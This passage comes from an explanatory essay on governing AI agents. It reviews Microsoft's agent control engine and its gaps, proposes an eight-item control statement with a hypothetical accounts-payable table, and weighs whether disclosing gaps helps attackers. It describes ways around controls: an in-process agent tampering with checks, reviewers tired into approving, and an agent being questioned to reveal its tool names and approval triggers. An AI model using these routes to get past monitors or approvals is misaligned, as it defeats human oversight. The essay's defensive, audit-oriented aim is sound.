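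The new layer adopts the Agent Control Specification. Its engine can check an agent at eight points, from start-up to shutdown, including before and after each call to a model or tool. Runtime errors result in denial. According to Microsoft's *agt-policies*, loading also fails if the company has rules that no checkpoint would use, which prevents one way an agent could appear to be governed by rules that are never applied.

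The component that translates older policies keeps some of the old behaviour. It still treats an empty list of allowed tools as if there were no list, so an administrator who cleared the list to forbid all tools would remove the restriction instead. A maximum of zero tool calls does forbid every call.

The new engine only returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes the host, the software running the agent, responsible for calling the engine and carrying out that verdict. The engine stores nothing between calls, so the host must also supply the session's history and the labels on its data. In its announcement, Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document. If the host leaves that earlier read out of the history, the engine will have no basis for refusing the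 post.

Under Anderson's requirements, the reference monitor includes the host as well as the engine. Testing the engine alone cannot show that every action reaches it. The toolkit also runs inside the application, without a separate proxy, which Microsoft presents as an advantage. But an agent that can run its own code in the same process might be able to interfere with the check. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network restrictions beneath the toolkit.

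Rubinlake reports that an independent team found 15 ways around the toolkit's controls, though it judged the architecture sound on paper. It found no cited production deployments. Microsoft's documents are unusually open about gaps, but a company choosing the toolkit should test the version and configuration it plans to use.

### What a control statement should contain

A control statement is a short description of what a control does and where it stops. For each class of harm, it should contain eight items:

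1. **Mechanism.** What the control compares, blocks or records.
2. **Kind.** Whether it is preventive or detective for the act named in the statement.
3. **Point of enforcement.** Where in the path from model to outside system it acts.
4. **Paths not covered.** Other routes to the same harm, and harmful acts that look permitted.
5. **Behaviour on failure.** What happens if the control crashes, receives no answer or has no policy loaded.
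6. **Authority to change it.** Who can alter or disable the control, and whether the agent can.
7. **Measured error rates.** How much harm it misses and how much legitimate work it blocks, with the test and date.
8. **Time to detection.** How long a harmful act can go unnoticed if it passes.

This list combines several sources, and no single source appears to set out all eight items together. The questions about coverage, tampering and testing come from Anderson's requirements, and the labels for the kind of control come from AWS and ISO. Microsoft's warnings show why the statement must cover missing policies and uncovered paths.

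The last two items draw on measurements such as those of Li and colleagues, whose detector found every attack on AgentDojo but raised three false alarms in 93 tasks. On their own benchmark, it missed a third of the attacks but raised no false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little unless the statement names the test. Uber's sensor collects records from employees' computers once an hour, so analysis of a harmful act may start almost an hour late. A separate check immediately blocks credentials in prompts. Calling the whole system either preventive or detective would therefore misdescribe one of these parts.

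Microsoft's performance figures are a good example of stating what a measurement covers. Checking a rule takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but a governed exchange between agents on different machines takes about 5 to 50 milliseconds. The threat model has no comparable figures for how often the toolkit stops an attack.

An untested control can still have a useful statement, as long as the entry for error rates reads "not measured".

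### The accounts-payable agent's statement

Suppose the company has repaired its gate so that it now checks payees as well as amounts, and also checks labels on outgoing email. The controller approves payments from her own login, and the payment tool accepts each approval only once and only for the exact payment she approved. The head of finance signs every version of the policy. The test results below are hypothetical.

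| Item | Capability misuse | Exfiltration | Self-approval | Policy drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Compares payee and amount with the policy | Compares the recipient with the data's permitted readers | Requires the controller's approval of the exact payment | Compares the signed policy with the results of trial requests |
| Kind | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive | Detective |
| Point of enforcement | Gate, before the bank receives the request | Gate, before the mail server receives the message | Payment tool, before it contacts the bank | Nightly, after a wrong rule may have taken effect |
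| Paths not covered | Duplicate invoices from suppliers on file | Files with wrong labels; domain-name lookups | Careless approval; theft of the controller's login | Changes reversed before the nightly check; systems with no trial request |
| Behaviour on failure | Holds payments, including when no policy is loaded | Holds messages | Holds the payment; silence is a refusal | Alerts the auditor if the check does not run |
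| Authority to change it | Head of finance signs; engineer installs | Data owner sets labels; engineer installs | Identity administrator | Auditor |
| Measured errors | Passed 80 of 1,000 unauthorised payments; held 5 of 1,000 valid ones | Passed 12 of 200 leaks; held 9 of 300 valid messages | Passed 0 of 50 forged or reused approvals; careless approval not measured | Missed 2 of 20 planted changes; no false alarms in 30 nights |
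| Time to detection | Up to 24 hours, from the bank statement | No later check | Up to 24 hours for a payment without a valid approval | Up to 24 hours for changes that the trials cover |

The company's position is weakest in the exfiltration column. The gate misses 6 per cent of the test leaks, and the company has no second control to find them and could not recover the data even if it did. It should probably improve its exfiltration controls next, even though the payment gate has a slightly higher miss rate.

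Zero failures in 50 tests is consistent with a control that fails about once in 17 attempts. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *f* is about 5.8 per cent. The tests do not measure the controller's judgement, which may matter more. Microsoft's team found that the weakness it exploited most consistently was the ability to bypass human approval, partly by tiring reviewers with requests.

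The company could describe the same controls in a misleading way without writing anything plainly invented.

| Misleading statement | Corrected statement |
|---|---|
| "The gate prevents unauthorised payments." | "The gate blocks payments to accounts outside the supplier file and holds payments above $5,000 for approval. It does not recognise duplicate invoices. In testing, 80 of 1,000 unauthorised payments passed. A clerk checks the bank statement each evening." |
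| "Data leakage prevention protects all supplier information." | "The gate blocks email when a file's label excludes the recipient. It does not cover mislabelled files or domain-name lookups. No later check looks for leaks." |
| "A person approves every large payment." | "The controller must approve each payment above $5,000 from her own login. We have tested forged and reused approvals, but not how often she approves a harmful request." |
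| "Policy controls govern the agent at all times." | "The gate loaded policy version 14 at 06:00 and held a trial payment of $5,001. We repeat the trial each night, so a wrong limit could last almost a day." |

The corrections give an auditor something to test. The last one would also have revealed that the agent in Microsoft's example had no policy loaded, because someone would have had to fill in the version number and the trial result.

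The statement needs a date and an owner, and the company should review it when changing the gate, a credential, a tool or the model. An old statement can drift from the system just as an old policy can.

### Whether disclosing gaps helps attackers

A list of uncovered paths could show an attacker where to start. Microsoft's evidence supports this objection, because many of its team's most damaging attacks depended on first learning specific details of the system, such as the names of its tools or the conditions that trigger a request for approval. Microsoft classes the disclosure of such details as a failure in its own right.

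But the team often obtained the details just by asking the agent. A company that relied on their secrecy would have had little protection, and customers and auditors who did not question the agent would not have known them. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related argument in 1975. Their principle of open design holds that a protection mechanism should depend on something easier to protect, such as a key, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works.

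Secrecy still has some value. A fraudster who knows that an alert goes off at $4,000 can ask for $3,900. A newly discovered flaw, unlike a lasting limit of the design, can also be repaired. Aim Security waited until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before describing it publicly, which gave customers the information without exposing them to a working attack.

The company can meet most of the objection by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Suppliers and customers need to know that the email control depends on labels and missed 6 per cent of test leaks, but not the names of mislabelled folders. An auditor or insurer may need the exact paths and test cases, under a duty of confidence. The agent should not receive the detailed version or the gate's alert thresholds, because an outsider may be able to extract anything the agent can read.

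Some gaps will be dangerous to publish and impossible to fix quickly. When this happens, the company can withhold the details for a set period, tell the people who depend on the control that its protection is incomplete, and add a temporary restriction. If the gap involves unlabelled files, for example, the company could stop the agent from sending attachments until someone has labelled them. It should remove the word "prevents" from its public statement until it fixes the gap.
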